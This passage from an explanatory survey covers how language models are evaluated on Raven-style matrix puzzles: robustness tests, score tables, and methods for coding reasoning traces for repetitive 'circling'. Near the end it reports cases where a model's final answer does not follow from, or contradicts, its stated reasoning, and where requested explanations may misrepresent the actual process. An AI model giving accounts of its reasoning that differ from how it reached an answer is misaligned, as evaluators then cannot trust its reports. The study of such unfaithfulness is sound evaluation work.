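Some of the improvement with code may have come from extra reasoning. The prompt without code told GPT-4 to give only the answer, but with code GPT-4 could also reason at length, and it usually did. With code, it also sometimes refused to answer, citing too much uncertainty about the pattern. The researchers then regenerated the response until it included an answer. That is reasonable in a study of analogy, but an evaluator testing whether models commit to a rule should record such refusals as results.

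Seven months later, Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the criticism to the digit matrices. They moved the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random cell in one version and replaced the digits with other symbols in another. GPT-3 was no longer available, so they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with about 300 people. Both the people and the models had to produce the answer. The table shows the average percentage correct.

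| Solver | Original digits | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to scores, which counts against the idea that the models relied on familiar number sequences. But symbols have no natural order, so Lewis and Mitchell left out the progression problems, which are among the harder ones. The easier mix may have hidden a small drop in scores.

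Both models scored about 33 points lower when the blank was moved, while people scored slightly higher. A plausible explanation is that language models learn by predicting what comes next in a text. If the blank is in the last cell, the answer is the next thing to write, but if it is elsewhere, the model has to use the rule to go back and fill a gap. The earlier reply about counting doesn't obviously cover this result. When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 where the blank was, it was right in all nine positions, so it could at least find the gap. GPT-3.5 was right in only six, and may sometimes have misunderstood the task.

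Lewis and Mitchell prompted the models for only the answer, as briefly as possible, and left reasoning models to future work. Their result therefore shows that two models from 2023 depended on the position of the blank when they answered immediately. An evaluator can test a newer model for this dependence by moving the blank in a random half of the puzzles.

### Ten models on text and pictures

Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on 200 text puzzles and 140 picture puzzles. The models answered each text puzzle both by choosing from eight options and by giving a free answer. The picture puzzles came from RAVEN, 20 from each of its seven layouts, and each image showed the grid and the options together. Each model ran once. The researchers switched off reasoning in two models and left the others on their default reasoning settings.

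The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with an asterisk where reasoning was off. The newest models in the study, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, date from late 2025. No scores on Raven-style puzzles have been published for later models, so the table doesn't show what current models can do.

| Solver | Text, eight options | Text, free answer | Pictures, eight options |
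|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0 | 60.5 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.5 | 46.0 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 56.0 | 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4* | 56.0 | 38.5 | 20.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.5 | 49.5 | 10.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast* | 69.0 | 55.5 | 8.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.0 | 41.0 | 20.7 |
| GLM 4.6V | 32.0 | 17.0 | 35.7 |
| GLM 4.5V | 3.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48.5 | 57.0 | 49.3 |
| People | 43 | 44 | 81.4 |

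People scored much higher on the pictures than on the text, while most models scored lower. Eight of the ten models beat the human average on text with answer options, and six beat it with free answers. On pictures, none came close to the human score, and three did no better than guessing, which would give 12.5%.

The text and picture sets contain different puzzles with different rules, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure how much perception lowers a model's score. Measuring that would require the same puzzles in both forms. But if the picture puzzles had been harder, people should have struggled with them too. The contrast with people is therefore good evidence that the models had trouble reading the pictures or reasoning from them.

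The answer options support the same conclusion. The pictures came from the original RAVEN, so a solver that read the options accurately could have scored close to 100% with the counting shortcut. The best model scored 49.3%, so the models either didn't use the shortcut or misread the options too often for it to work.

The human figures also need care. Haznitrama and colleagues take the 81.4% from the 2019 paper that introduced RAVEN. The text averages come from their own pilot of nine people aged 18 to 31, who could take notes. Even if all 135 answers in a format were independent, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way. Scores on Raven's test also peak at around age 20 and then decline, so *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) compares programs with the median of the best-performing age group. A model that beats the general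 population's average might not beat that median.

The effect of the answer format varied by model. GPT-5's score rose from 54.0% with options to 60.5% with free answers, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56.0% to 38.5%. With 200 puzzles and one run, a difference of less than about 10 points could be due to chance, so only Claude Sonnet 4's drop is large enough to treat as real.

However, a model can gain points by guessing only when it has options. Suppose a model picks at random whenever it doesn't know the answer. Claude Sonnet 4's 56.0% then corresponds to knowing about 50% of the answers, which leaves a fall of 11 points. GPT-5's 54.0% corresponds to knowing about 47%, so its rise grows to 13 points, and Qwen3-VL-235B's rise grows from 8.5 to 16. This correction is rough, because models can also eliminate some options before guessing. But it supports Haznitrama and colleagues' view that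 different models do better in different formats, so a ranking based on one format could change with the other.

One of GPT-5's free answers shows why the answer format matters. The rules required five lower-case vowels and four capital letters. GPT-5 concluded that the cell needed six vowels and wrote "aeiOuEsTH", which has six vowels and four capitals, but only four of the vowels are lower-case. Haznitrama and colleagues treat this as a failure to carry out the rules the model had derived. But the string has the number of vowels GPT-5 stated, so the mistake seems to be in the rule itself, which was nearly right. If GPT-5 had been given eight options and only one had contained four capitals, it might have chosen that one and received full credit.

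When given answer options, GLM 4.5V got 7 of the 200 text puzzles right (3.5%), while guessing would get about 25. Poor rule induction alone shouldn't push a model so far below chance. More likely, many of its runs ended without a readable answer, which is consistent with its much higher score with reasoning off. An evaluator who sees a score below chance should count the missing answers before drawing any conclusion about rules.

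Haznitrama and colleagues also compared their picture-puzzle scores with scores on ARC-AGI-2, the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier. The two correlated at 0.87, which they interpret as a sign that both tests measure abstract visual reasoning. But only six of the ten models had ARC-AGI-2 scores, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.99, and the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect.

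The correlation also depends heavily on one model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, while the other five scored between 4.9% and 9.9%. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation drops to about 0.75, which is not statistically significant with five models. The correlation across all six models was also the highest of several the researchers calculated, so it is likely to be partly luck. The result is a reason to repeat the comparison with more models, but not to use matrix scores as a substitute for ARC-AGI-2.

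### Longer rows, larger numbers and uncertain values

For I-RAVEN-X, Camposampiero and colleagues kept the familiar rules but made them harder to apply. Each row has ten cells instead of three, and values can range up to 1,000 instead of 10. They tested two ordinary language models, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 70B. They also tested three reasoning models from early 2025: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek's R1 and a smaller model derived from R1.

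The table shows two kinds of accuracy for the ordinary puzzles and for the long rows with the widest range of values. Task accuracy is the percentage of whole puzzles that a model gets right. Arithmetic accuracy is the percentage of correct predictions among attributes that follow an addition or subtraction rule. The scores for GPT-4 and Llama-3 come from disentangled prompts, and those for o3-mini from its high reasoning setting.

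| Model | Ordinary puzzles: task | Ordinary puzzles: arithmetic | Long rows, wide range: task | Long rows, wide range: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0 | 45.0 | 74.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 93.2 | 73.6 | 76.6 | 8.4 |
| o3-mini | 92.6 | 86.1 | 80.6 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6 | 74.8 | 82.8 | 65.8 |

On average, arithmetic accuracy fell from 59.3% to 4.4% for the two language models and from 80.5% to 63.0% for the two reasoning models. Reasoning at length clearly helped, though it may have helped as much with the calculation as with the rule, since the last cell of a long row can be the sum of nine numbers. But GPT-4 sometimes missed the rule even when the arithmetic was trivial. In an example from Hersche and colleagues, the first two rows are 8 2 6 and 1 0 1, and the third begins 8 7. The last number in each row is the first minus the second, so the answer is 1, but GPT-4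 answered 6.

The task scores hide most of this. GPT-4 solved 76.6% of the hardest puzzles even though it got only 8.4% of the arithmetic attributes right. The reason is that most attributes don't follow an arithmetic rule, and balanced options reward partial knowledge. Each puzzle has three attributes. Shape never follows an arithmetic rule, while size and colour each do so a quarter of the time. Consider a solver that always fails on arithmetic and always succeeds on everything else:

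- In 9 puzzles out of 16, neither size nor colour follows an arithmetic rule, and the solver gets the answer right.
- In 6 out of 16, one of them does. Two options remain, and the solver is right half of the time.
- In 1 out of 16, both do. Four options remain, and the solver is right a quarter of the time.

The expected score is 76.6%, the same as GPT-4's. A model can therefore get a score that looks respectable while failing completely on one of the four rules, so evaluators should report accuracy separately for each rule.

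On the ordinary puzzles, R1's arithmetic accuracy was slightly higher than GPT-4's, yet its task accuracy was almost 13 points lower, so arithmetic can't explain the gap. Part of the reason may be that R1 saw all three attributes in a single prompt and answered once, while GPT-4 had separate prompts and a majority vote. With entangled prompts, GPT-4 did worse than R1. The remaining errors could come from the simpler rules, from combining the attributes, or from unreadable answers, and the two accuracy figures aren't enough to separate these causes.

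Camposampiero and colleagues then made the input uncertain, to imitate imperfect perception. One method adds as many as ten attributes with random values unrelated to the answer. A solver can't find a rule for these, so it has to decide when to stop looking. The other replaces each exact value with several possible values and their probabilities. In the hardest version, the correct value has a probability as low as 0.51. Since this is still more than all the others combined, a solver could recover the original puzzle by taking the most probable value in each cell.

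Each method alone lowered task accuracy moderately. Ten random attributes lowered o3-mini from 81.0% to 69.8% and R1 from 82.8% to 77.0%. Uncertain values lowered o3-mini to 75.6% and R1 to 63.0%. Together, the two methods lowered o3-mini to 17.0% and R1 to about 23%, not far above chance.

Camposampiero and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts may have made patterns harder to detect, or that the models can't reason consistently about several uncertain quantities at once. Arithmetic accuracy complicates both explanations. It stayed at 41.1% for o3-mini and 45.3% for R1, so the models still predicted many of the harder attributes correctly while getting most of the puzzles wrong. They may have failed on the other attributes, or found the right values and lost them before answering. Recording the model's prediction for every attribute, along with its final answer, would show which happened.

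## Recognising circling in a reasoning trace

A score of zero can't show whether a model circled or never found a rule, so the evaluator has to read the reasoning traces and record what the model did with each candidate rule. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports an average of 106 words such as "wait" and "but" per response, across 6,023 responses. Counting these words isn't enough to identify circling, because a model may write "wait" before going back to an old rule, testing a new one or correcting a sum.

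### Coding a trace

It helps to work out what each plausible rule predicts before reading any traces. In the number puzzle with rows 2 4 6, 3 5 7 and 1 3 ?, at least three rules fit the first row:

| Label | Rule | Last cell, first row | Last cell, second row | Missing cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Add 2 each time | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| B | The third number is the sum of the first two | 6 | 8 | 4 |
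| C | Each row keeps one parity (all even or all odd) | even | odd | any odd number |

Rule B fails on the second row, which ends in 7, and this is the only decisive check among the three rules. Rule C, the parity rule, fits the whole grid but doesn't determine the answer, because 1, 5 and 17 would all satisfy it.

The coder then goes through the trace and records five things each time the model mentions a candidate rule:

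1. which rule it is, and whether it is new or a return
2. which cells the model compares with the rule, if any
3. whether those cells could have rejected the rule
4. the result of the comparison
5. any commitment to an answer, and whether the model later withdraws it

Here is a constructed trace that ends at the output limit:

| Mention | Text | Rule | New or return | Cells compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
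| 1 | The first row goes up by 2 each time. | A | new | first row |
| 2 | But 2 + 4 is also 6, so the last number could be a sum. | B | new | first row |
| 3 | Or maybe each row keeps one parity, since 2, 4 and 6 are all even. | C | new | first row |
| 4 | Steps of 2 would be simpler, and they give 2, 4, 6. | A | return | first row |
| 5 | The sum works just as well, because 2 and 4 make 6. | B | return | first row |
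| 6 | Then again, there isn't an odd number anywhere in the top row. | C | return | first row |
| 7 | Adding 2 does seem the most natural reading, so | A | return | none |

The model mentions the three rules in the order A B C A B C A, so four of the seven mentions are returns. This trace counts as circling because the model keeps returning to the same rules without making a decisive check, since it compares them only with the first row, and never commits to one.

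The order of the letters doesn't prove circling, though. Suppose another model also goes through A B C A B C A. At the fourth mention, it tries A on the second row and gets 7, which is correct. At the fifth, it tries B, expects 8, finds 7 and drops B. At the sixth, it notes that C holds but leaves the answer open, and at the seventh it goes back to A and answers 5. This trace also has four returns, but they include a decisive check and end in a commitment.

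Trying rule A on the second row doesn't reject anything, because A passes. The coder should still record it as a test, since A could have failed. It is reasonable to commit to a rule that has passed such a test.

Some conventions make the coding more consistent. Consecutive sentences about the same rule count as one mention. Two wordings count as one rule if they predict the same last cell in every row, as "add 2" and "the first number plus 4" do here. In puzzles with several attributes, the coder should treat each attribute separately. A model that goes from shape to colour and back to shape may simply be solving two parts of the puzzle, much as Carpenter's students did when they rescanned the same cells for a second rule.

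A statement like "I'm confident now" shouldn't count as a commitment unless an answer follows, because DeepSeek's R1 often expresses confidence in a conclusion and then examines it again, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* describes. The model may also retract an answer after giving it. *PhD Knowledge Not Required* (Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which R1 retracted its answers to a word puzzle 58 times.

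A language model can do much of the labelling if people check its work. For *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, the researchers read traces to develop a set of labels, then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o their rules and some hand-labelled examples. GPT-4o labelled 400 traces, 100 from each of four tasks, and the researchers inspected the results. Those labels marked stages of reasoning, so labels for candidate rules would need their own check, ideally by having two people label a sample of traces independently. Any cut-off for how many returns make a trace "circling" would be arbitrary, so it is better to report the numbers of returns, tests and decisive checks.

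### What traces from matrix puzzles show

Haznitrama and colleagues read traces from their matrix puzzles and describe three kinds of failure. In some traces, the model invents features that aren't in the picture or the text. In others, it overlooks a simple local rule, such as joining two strings together, and looks for a more elaborate one, such as a "symmetry grid". In free-answer puzzles, a model may state the right constraints and then write a string that breaks the actual rule. Their example is GPT-5's string with too few lower-case vowels, described earlier.

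In most of the quoted examples, the model seems to have committed to a bad rule. In one text puzzle, GPT-5 counted the capital letters down the second column as 0, 1 and 2, and concluded that the third column had to follow the same sequence. It didn't, and GPT-5 chose the wrong option. In a picture puzzle, GPT-5 described the figures in a row as combining to fill all nine positions, but the real pattern was much simpler.

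None of the quoted passages shows a model alternating between rival rules. But the researchers chose these short excerpts as illustrations and give no frequencies, so the excerpts can't show that circling was rare. Haznitrama and colleagues don't count how often any model returned to a candidate rule, even for the two models that exhausted their output limits. The runs that reached those limits would be the most useful to code for circling.

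The researchers do count returns to rejected rules in another task, a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The model sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and learns after each card whether it was right. Once the feedback has ruled out at least one rule, the researchers measure how often the model's next choices follow a rejected rule. When sorting pictures of cards, weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule, either drifting away from it or going back to a rejected one.

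The same measure would work on matrix traces. After the first rejection in a trace, the evaluator can calculate the share of later rule mentions that return to a rejected rule. These returns are a different problem from those in the constructed trace, where none of the three rules had been ruled out. A model that returns to B after finding that B fails on the second row has already made the decisive check and isn't using the result.

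### Right ideas abandoned in mathematics and science

On other tasks, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, measured how often a model leaves a promising idea unfinished, which they call underthinking. They studied R1 and an earlier preview version of it, as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, a smaller reasoning model, on contest mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

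They first divided each response into separate "thoughts". They read QwQ's responses and collected expressions that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B to find these expressions in each response and classify each one as a real change or just a habit of style. The real changes marked the boundaries between thoughts.

Two smaller models derived from R1 then judged the thoughts. Each judge received the problem, one thought and the correct answer. It decided whether the thought could lead to that answer and rated its confidence out of 2. A thought counted as correct if either judge gave it a 2.

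The underthinking score measures how much of a wrong response comes after its first correct thought. If T is the number of tokens in the response and T̂ is the number up to the end of the first correct thought, the response scores 1 − T̂/T. A response with no correct thought scores 0. The overall score is the average across all wrong responses.

In their example, QwQ spent its first 411 tokens recognising that two equations resembled those of ellipses, an idea that could have solved the problem. It then moved through 24 more thoughts and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens in total. The score is 1 − 411/7681 = 0.946, so almost 95% of the response came after that first idea.

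Wang and colleagues found that wrong responses were much longer than right ones and switched thoughts far more often. Difficulty could explain part of this, since harder problems lead to more switching and presumably more errors. More strikingly, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought. Average underthinking scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model and the test.

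The judging method doesn't support the 70% figure well. The researchers tested it on 90 final thoughts from QwQ's responses to contest problems, using the final answer to determine whether each thought was correct. The method correctly labelled 82.9% of the 35 correct thoughts, but it also labelled 18.2% of the 55 wrong ones as correct.

At that error rate, the judges are likely to make at least one mistake in a long response. If a response contains six wrong thoughts and the errors are independent, the chance that the judges accept at least one as correct is 1 − 0.818⁶, or about 70%. With ten wrong thoughts it is about 87%. These errors would also raise the underthinking score, to an average of about 0.52 for ten wrong thoughts of equal length, even though the model never had a correct idea.

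The real effect may be smaller because errors on the same problem probably aren't independent. A judge that misreads one thought may misread the next in the same way. But the test used only final thoughts, whereas the main finding depends on early ones that the model abandoned. The judges have the answer and are good at mathematics. In a separate test, one solved about 61% of the problems from a 2024 contest. They could turn a vague opening into a solution that the original model would not have reached.

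The 70% figure could therefore come largely from errors in judging, although the study doesn't show that it does. A separate experiment provides better evidence of underthinking, because penalising switches between thoughts raised accuracy somewhat.

For matrix puzzles, a program can replace this kind of judge by checking whether a rule fits all the given cells and produces the right answer. T̂ is then the point where the model first states such a rule. In the constructed trace, that is the first of seven mentions. If all seven are equally long, the score is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. However, a model that names A and then tries six new rules would get the same score, so the evaluator still needs to count returns to tell circling from a wide search.

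### Repetition and rumination

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that R1 usually starts a trace by restating the problem, works through a long first attempt, and then reconsiders repeatedly before settling on an answer. In some reconsiderations, it follows a new approach to the end. In others, it quickly drops a new idea or ruminates on one it has already examined.

One of their examples, from a mathematics test, is close to circling. The problem asks how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. R1 treated the three friends as a single block and got 720, which is correct. It then tried fixing Pierre's seat, got 240, and wrote a question about which answer was right. Many steps later, it fixed someone's seat again, got 240 again and repeated the question. Later, it got a third answer, 480.

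Trying both methods on a smaller table would have shown which was right. With four people, the three friends always sit together, so all six possible seatings count. Treating the friends as a block gives 6, while the method that produced 240 gives 2 because it assumes that Pierre sits between the other two. This check is equivalent to trying a candidate rule on the second row of a matrix puzzle.

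To measure rumination across many traces, the researchers used two statistics. One is the share of five-word sequences that are repeats. The other is lexical entropy, which measures the variety of words:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

Here N is the number of words in the trace and p(w) is the share of them that are the word w. The result is 1 if every word is different and falls towards 0 as a few words make up more of the trace. Both statistics indicated more rumination on harder mathematics problems. Tasks on which R1 spent a lot of time reconsidering didn't necessarily have high rumination rates, so time spent reconsidering is a poor substitute for measuring repetition.

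These statistics take little computation but can miss circling. The constructed trace has a repetition rate of zero because no five-word sequence occurs twice in it. False positives are also likely on matrix puzzles, because a model may write out the same row several times while testing different rules on it. This raises the repetition rate even though every test is useful.

The entropy formula works better when applied to the coded rules instead of the words. The sequence A B C A B C A scores 0.55, while seven different rules would score 1. But the trace that reached the right answer used the same rules in the same order, so it also scores 0.55. An evaluator can use low scores to choose which traces to read first, but still needs the record of checks.

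A preliminary comparison in the same study found that Qwen3, a later open model, reasons much like R1, while OpenAI's gpt-oss has a very different reasoning pattern. Measures developed on R1's traces therefore may not work equally well on other models.

### When new candidates stop appearing

A model that has run out of new ideas may keep writing about old ones. Wu and colleagues looked for this in the traces of R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 594 word puzzles from the NPR Sunday Puzzle, an American radio programme. They used two methods to extract every answer that the models considered. One collected phrases in double quotation marks, and the other used a language model that the researchers had trained on hand-labelled examples.

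They then divided each trace into equal stretches and calculated what share of its candidates had appeared by the end of each stretch. Beyond a certain trace length, both models stopped finding new candidates and repeated earlier ones. That length differed between the two extraction methods, but the plateau appeared with both.

A plateau is expected because each curve shows a share of the candidates in that same trace and has to reach 100% eventually. The timing of the plateau is informative. If a curve levels off halfway through, the model spent the second half of its reasoning on answers it had already considered.

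In one example of circling, the puzzle was to name a famous person with three names, where the first and last letters of each name, in order, spell a European city and lake. R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both kept returning to Lugano, the correct place, with much the same reasoning each time. But neither made a serious search for a name that would fit, such as Lulu Garcia-Navarro, the journalist. R1 concluded that such a person was unlikely to exist, and Claude gave up because there were too many names to search.

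Returning to an old candidate can also lead to the right answer. In another puzzle, R1 found the correct answer, "continents", then used three times as many tokens on wrong alternatives before coming back to it. Wu and colleagues saw this pattern in ten of R1's responses. It wastes tokens, but it isn't circling if the model eventually commits to an answer.

For matrix puzzles, the evaluator can plot the number of different rules the model has proposed against tokens. In the constructed trace, the curve reaches three at the third mention and stays there. It does the same in the successful trace, where the model stopped proposing rules because it was testing the ones it had. A plateau therefore indicates circling only if the model makes no useful checks after it. Word puzzles also involve candidate answers, which are easier to extract than rules because a model can state the same rule in many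 ways.

### Right early, or wrong throughout

*The Illusion of Thinking* examined when correct solutions appear in a trace. Its puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, require planning a series of moves. The Apple researchers extracted every complete list of moves from the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran each list through a simulator. They could then tell where each solution appeared and whether it was correct without relying on another model's judgement.

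On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty, it tended to explore wrong solutions before finding a correct one. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, these patterns appeared at roughly one to four disks, five to seven, and eight or more.

The early-right pattern is a reason to look for cases in which a model finds the right rule of a matrix puzzle and keeps reasoning. But these results can't show how often Claude circled back to a solution, because when the same list of moves appeared more than once in a trace, the researchers kept only the first copy. This also makes it hard to check their claim that Claude often fixated on an early wrong solution. The puzzles in this study also supply all the rules, so a model has to follow rules rather than infer them.

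In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argues that the failures on hard puzzles came mainly from the design of the tests. In the Tower of Hanoi, each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. The original study also included river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, and scored the models as failing them. When Lawsen asked several models for a program to solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, nearly all the attempts succeeded, although there were too few for precise statistics.

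The Apple researchers later removed the impossible puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. They also pointed out that in the eight-disk puzzle, which requires 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around the 40th or 50th. A limit on answer length doesn't explain such an early error.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so that no single answer had to be long. The model still struggled with about eight or more disks. On river-crossing puzzles that have a solution, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. Lawsen was therefore right about the river crossings, but output limits don't fully explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi.

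None of this undermines the finding that, on easy puzzles, Claude often reached the correct solution early in its trace. Lawsen's objections concern the larger puzzles and don't address where solutions appear in the traces. The main limitation is that the finding comes from a single model.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of Gemini take turns at the Tower of Hanoi. In most trials the copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching a solution. This is closer to circling than the original study's results. It is also easy to detect, because the same arrangement of disks recurs and nobody has to interpret the text.

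### What a trace may not reveal

All these methods need a readable trace. The Apple researchers chose Claude and DeepSeek models for their analysis partly because OpenAI didn't give access to the traces of its o-series models. Some companies provide a summary instead. A summary could reduce the constructed trace to "the model considered three possible rules", which would hide all four returns, so an evaluator who finds no returns in a summary can't conclude that there were none.

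Asking a model to explain its reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it circled. Haznitrama and colleagues instructed their models to explain their thought process inside marked tags before answering. The passages they quote from GPT-5 may therefore be explanations written in response to that instruction rather than the reasoning GPT-5 did beforehand. Such an explanation could leave out indecision or include doubts that had no part in the original reasoning.

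Even a full trace may not reflect how the model produced its answer. On one word puzzle, Wu and colleagues found that R1 ended its reasoning with "I give up" and then answered with the pair "penne" and "penné", which appears nowhere in the trace. The excerpts from matrix traces contain a similar mismatch. Gemini 3 Pro concluded that a missing string should have 8 characters, but the string it gave, T4Z]LBEBUM6, has 11. It may have revised the length in a part of the trace that the researchers didn't quote, or the answer may not have come from the stated reasoning.

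A model's returns to earlier rules may also be partly a habit of style. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* warns that R1's seemingly human reasoning could reflect its training data, which included selected and corrected traces. A model trained on examples full of reconsideration might write "alternatively, it could be a sum" even when its answer is no longer in doubt.

The evaluator can check whether each answer follows from the last rule the model favoured. On the number puzzle, a model that settles on the sum and then answers 5 is correct, but its answer doesn't follow from its stated rule. If many traces have mismatches like this, the record of candidate rules is a poor guide to how the model reached its answers. The record can still help explain why a run didn't finish, because returning to earlier rules uses up tokens whether or not those rules determine the answer.

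## Finding why a model returns to the same rules

A coded trace can show that a model kept returning to the same rules, but not why. If the puzzle allows more than one answer, no check could have singled one out, so the evaluator should rule that out first. The next section covers models that test rules poorly or don't answer at the right time. The table lists six other explanations, each with an observation that would favour it. Several may apply to the same run.

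| Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The search is too large | The model keeps naming new combinations of rules, and its runs get several times longer with each added attribute |
| The model wrongly rejects the right rule | A miscount or other slip comes just before the rejection, and the model succeeds once someone corrects it |
| Extra reasoning makes a good answer worse | The model favours the right rule early in the trace and a wrong one later |
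| The next useful step is hard to find | A hint or a stronger model gets past the point where the run stalled |
| The model makes the same choice every time | More random sampling gets it past that point, and its runs become about as short as they should be |
| Repeated text encourages more repetition | The model moves on after the evaluator removes or rewords the repeated passages |

### How large the search is

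A model might run out of tokens because there are too many rules to try. In puzzles like RAVEN's, where each of three attributes can follow one of four kinds of rule, the number of checks depends on how the model searches. Testing one attribute at a time takes at most 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 checks, while testing complete combinations, such as "constant shape, progression in size, arithmetic in colour", may take up to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

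The difference grows if the solver also has to find each rule's settings. Four progressions, two arithmetic rules, two distributions of three and the constant rule make nine specific rules per attribute, so the totals become 27 and 729. If each check takes 100 tokens, 27 checks use 2,700 tokens and 729 use 72,900. The second figure exceeds both token budgets that Haznitrama and colleagues stated in their prompts.

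An evaluator can change the number of attributes to test whether a model searches for each attribute's rule separately or searches through combinations of rules. With four kinds of rule, going from three attributes to four raises the number of checks from 12 to 16 in the separate search, but from 64 to 256 in the combined search. If a model's runs barely lengthen, it is probably treating the attributes separately, so the size of the search is unlikely to be why it runs out of tokens.

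In the puzzle above, rejecting "shape is constant" eliminates 16 of the 64 combinations, while rejecting one complete combination eliminates only that one. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) analyse this difference mathematically in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*. They describe reasoning as a series of attempts, each made up of steps. After each failed attempt, the model tries to locate the mistake. They prove that if the model can reliably find the earliest mistake, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the number of steps. If it finds mistakes only in the second half of an attempt, its chance of getting the first step right doesn't improve for an exponentially long time.

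The proof of fast search assumes that the model never resumes from a step it has already rejected. Wolf and colleagues point out that without this assumption, the model could cycle indefinitely. A small search therefore guarantees little unless the model keeps track of its rejections, as the goal monitor did in BETTERAVEN.

The figures of 12 and 64 also apply only if the solver knows which attributes and rules to consider. In string puzzles, it has to think of the attributes itself, and the list has no obvious end. The evaluator can test whether this is the problem by giving the model a list of the attributes and the kinds of rule. If its runs then finish, the model probably had trouble coming up with candidates rather than choosing between them.

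### Rejecting the right rule by mistake

A model may also find the right rule but reject it because of a mistake in testing it. In a string puzzle, it might propose that the length grows by one from cell to cell, miscount a string of six characters as seven, and reject the rule. The remaining rules are all wrong, so it may return to the right one, miscount again and reject it again. In a coded trace, this would look like a failure to accept the result of a decisive check, although the model accepted the result it calculated.

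Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, measured mistakes like this in traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model. The tasks were logic grids, planning problems and the 24 Game, in which the solver combines given numbers to make 24. A language model labelled what each step did, such as deriving a result or rejecting a hypothesis. A program then arranged the steps in a tree and worked out whether each rejected hypothesis could still have led to a correct solution. A wrong rejection affected a median of 37.5% of the tokens in a trace.

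However, traces with a wrong rejection were no more likely to run out of tokens than other traces of the same length on the same task. The odds of running out were 1.42 times as high when the model built on a hypothesis it had already rejected, and 0.82 times as high when it derived an old result again. These ratios are hard to interpret because every trace that runs out is as long as the limit allows, and few completed traces are comparable. Still, they are another reason to count returns to rejected rules separately.

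Li and colleagues also found that repeated derivations, checks and subgoals took up only about 3% of all tokens. This figure may understate how many tokens circling wastes, because it leaves out steps that only restate a result. The constructed trace in the previous section consists largely of such steps.

### A theory of harmful extra steps

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, argue that reasoning for too long can itself make an answer worse. In their theory, a model starts with a rough belief about the answer and revises it in steps. At each step it poses a smaller question, works out an answer to it and moves its belief in the direction that answer suggests. The error e is the difference between the belief and the truth, and after step k it is

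e_k = (1 − γα)e_{k−1} − γε

- α is how well the question bears on what the model still has wrong. At 1 the resulting evidence points straight at the truth, at 0 it is irrelevant, and below 0 it is misleading.
- ε is random error in answering the question. It averages zero, so it doesn't favour any direction.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is how much weight the model gives to the new evidence.

Useful evidence shrinks the old error by the factor 1 − γα, while the random error adds to it. Jin and colleagues conclude that the expected squared error falls and then rises. Early steps correct more error than they add because the belief is still far from the truth. Later steps have little left to correct but still add noise. Errors would therefore be lowest at an intermediate length of reasoning.

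Suppose the belief starts one unit from the truth, with γ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, and the random error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Each step multiplies the expected squared error by (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 and adds 0.5² × 0.5² = 0.0625. The first row of the table shows the expected squared error after each step. In the second row, α drops to 0 after the third step.

| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
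|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α stays at 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| α drops to 0 after step 3 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The error in the first row never rises. It levels off just below 0.10 because each step shrinks the old noise along with the rest of the error. According to the theorem's proof, the accumulated noise grows without limit, but a remark in the same appendix gives the level at which it stops growing when α and γ are constant. So the theory doesn't produce the predicted rise when these values are constant.

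The error can rise only if something gets worse along the way. The model's questions could become less relevant, as in the second row, or the model could start giving too much weight to new evidence. The error can rise even if α stays above 0. For example, if α dropped to 0.2 after the third step, the error would climb towards about 0.33.

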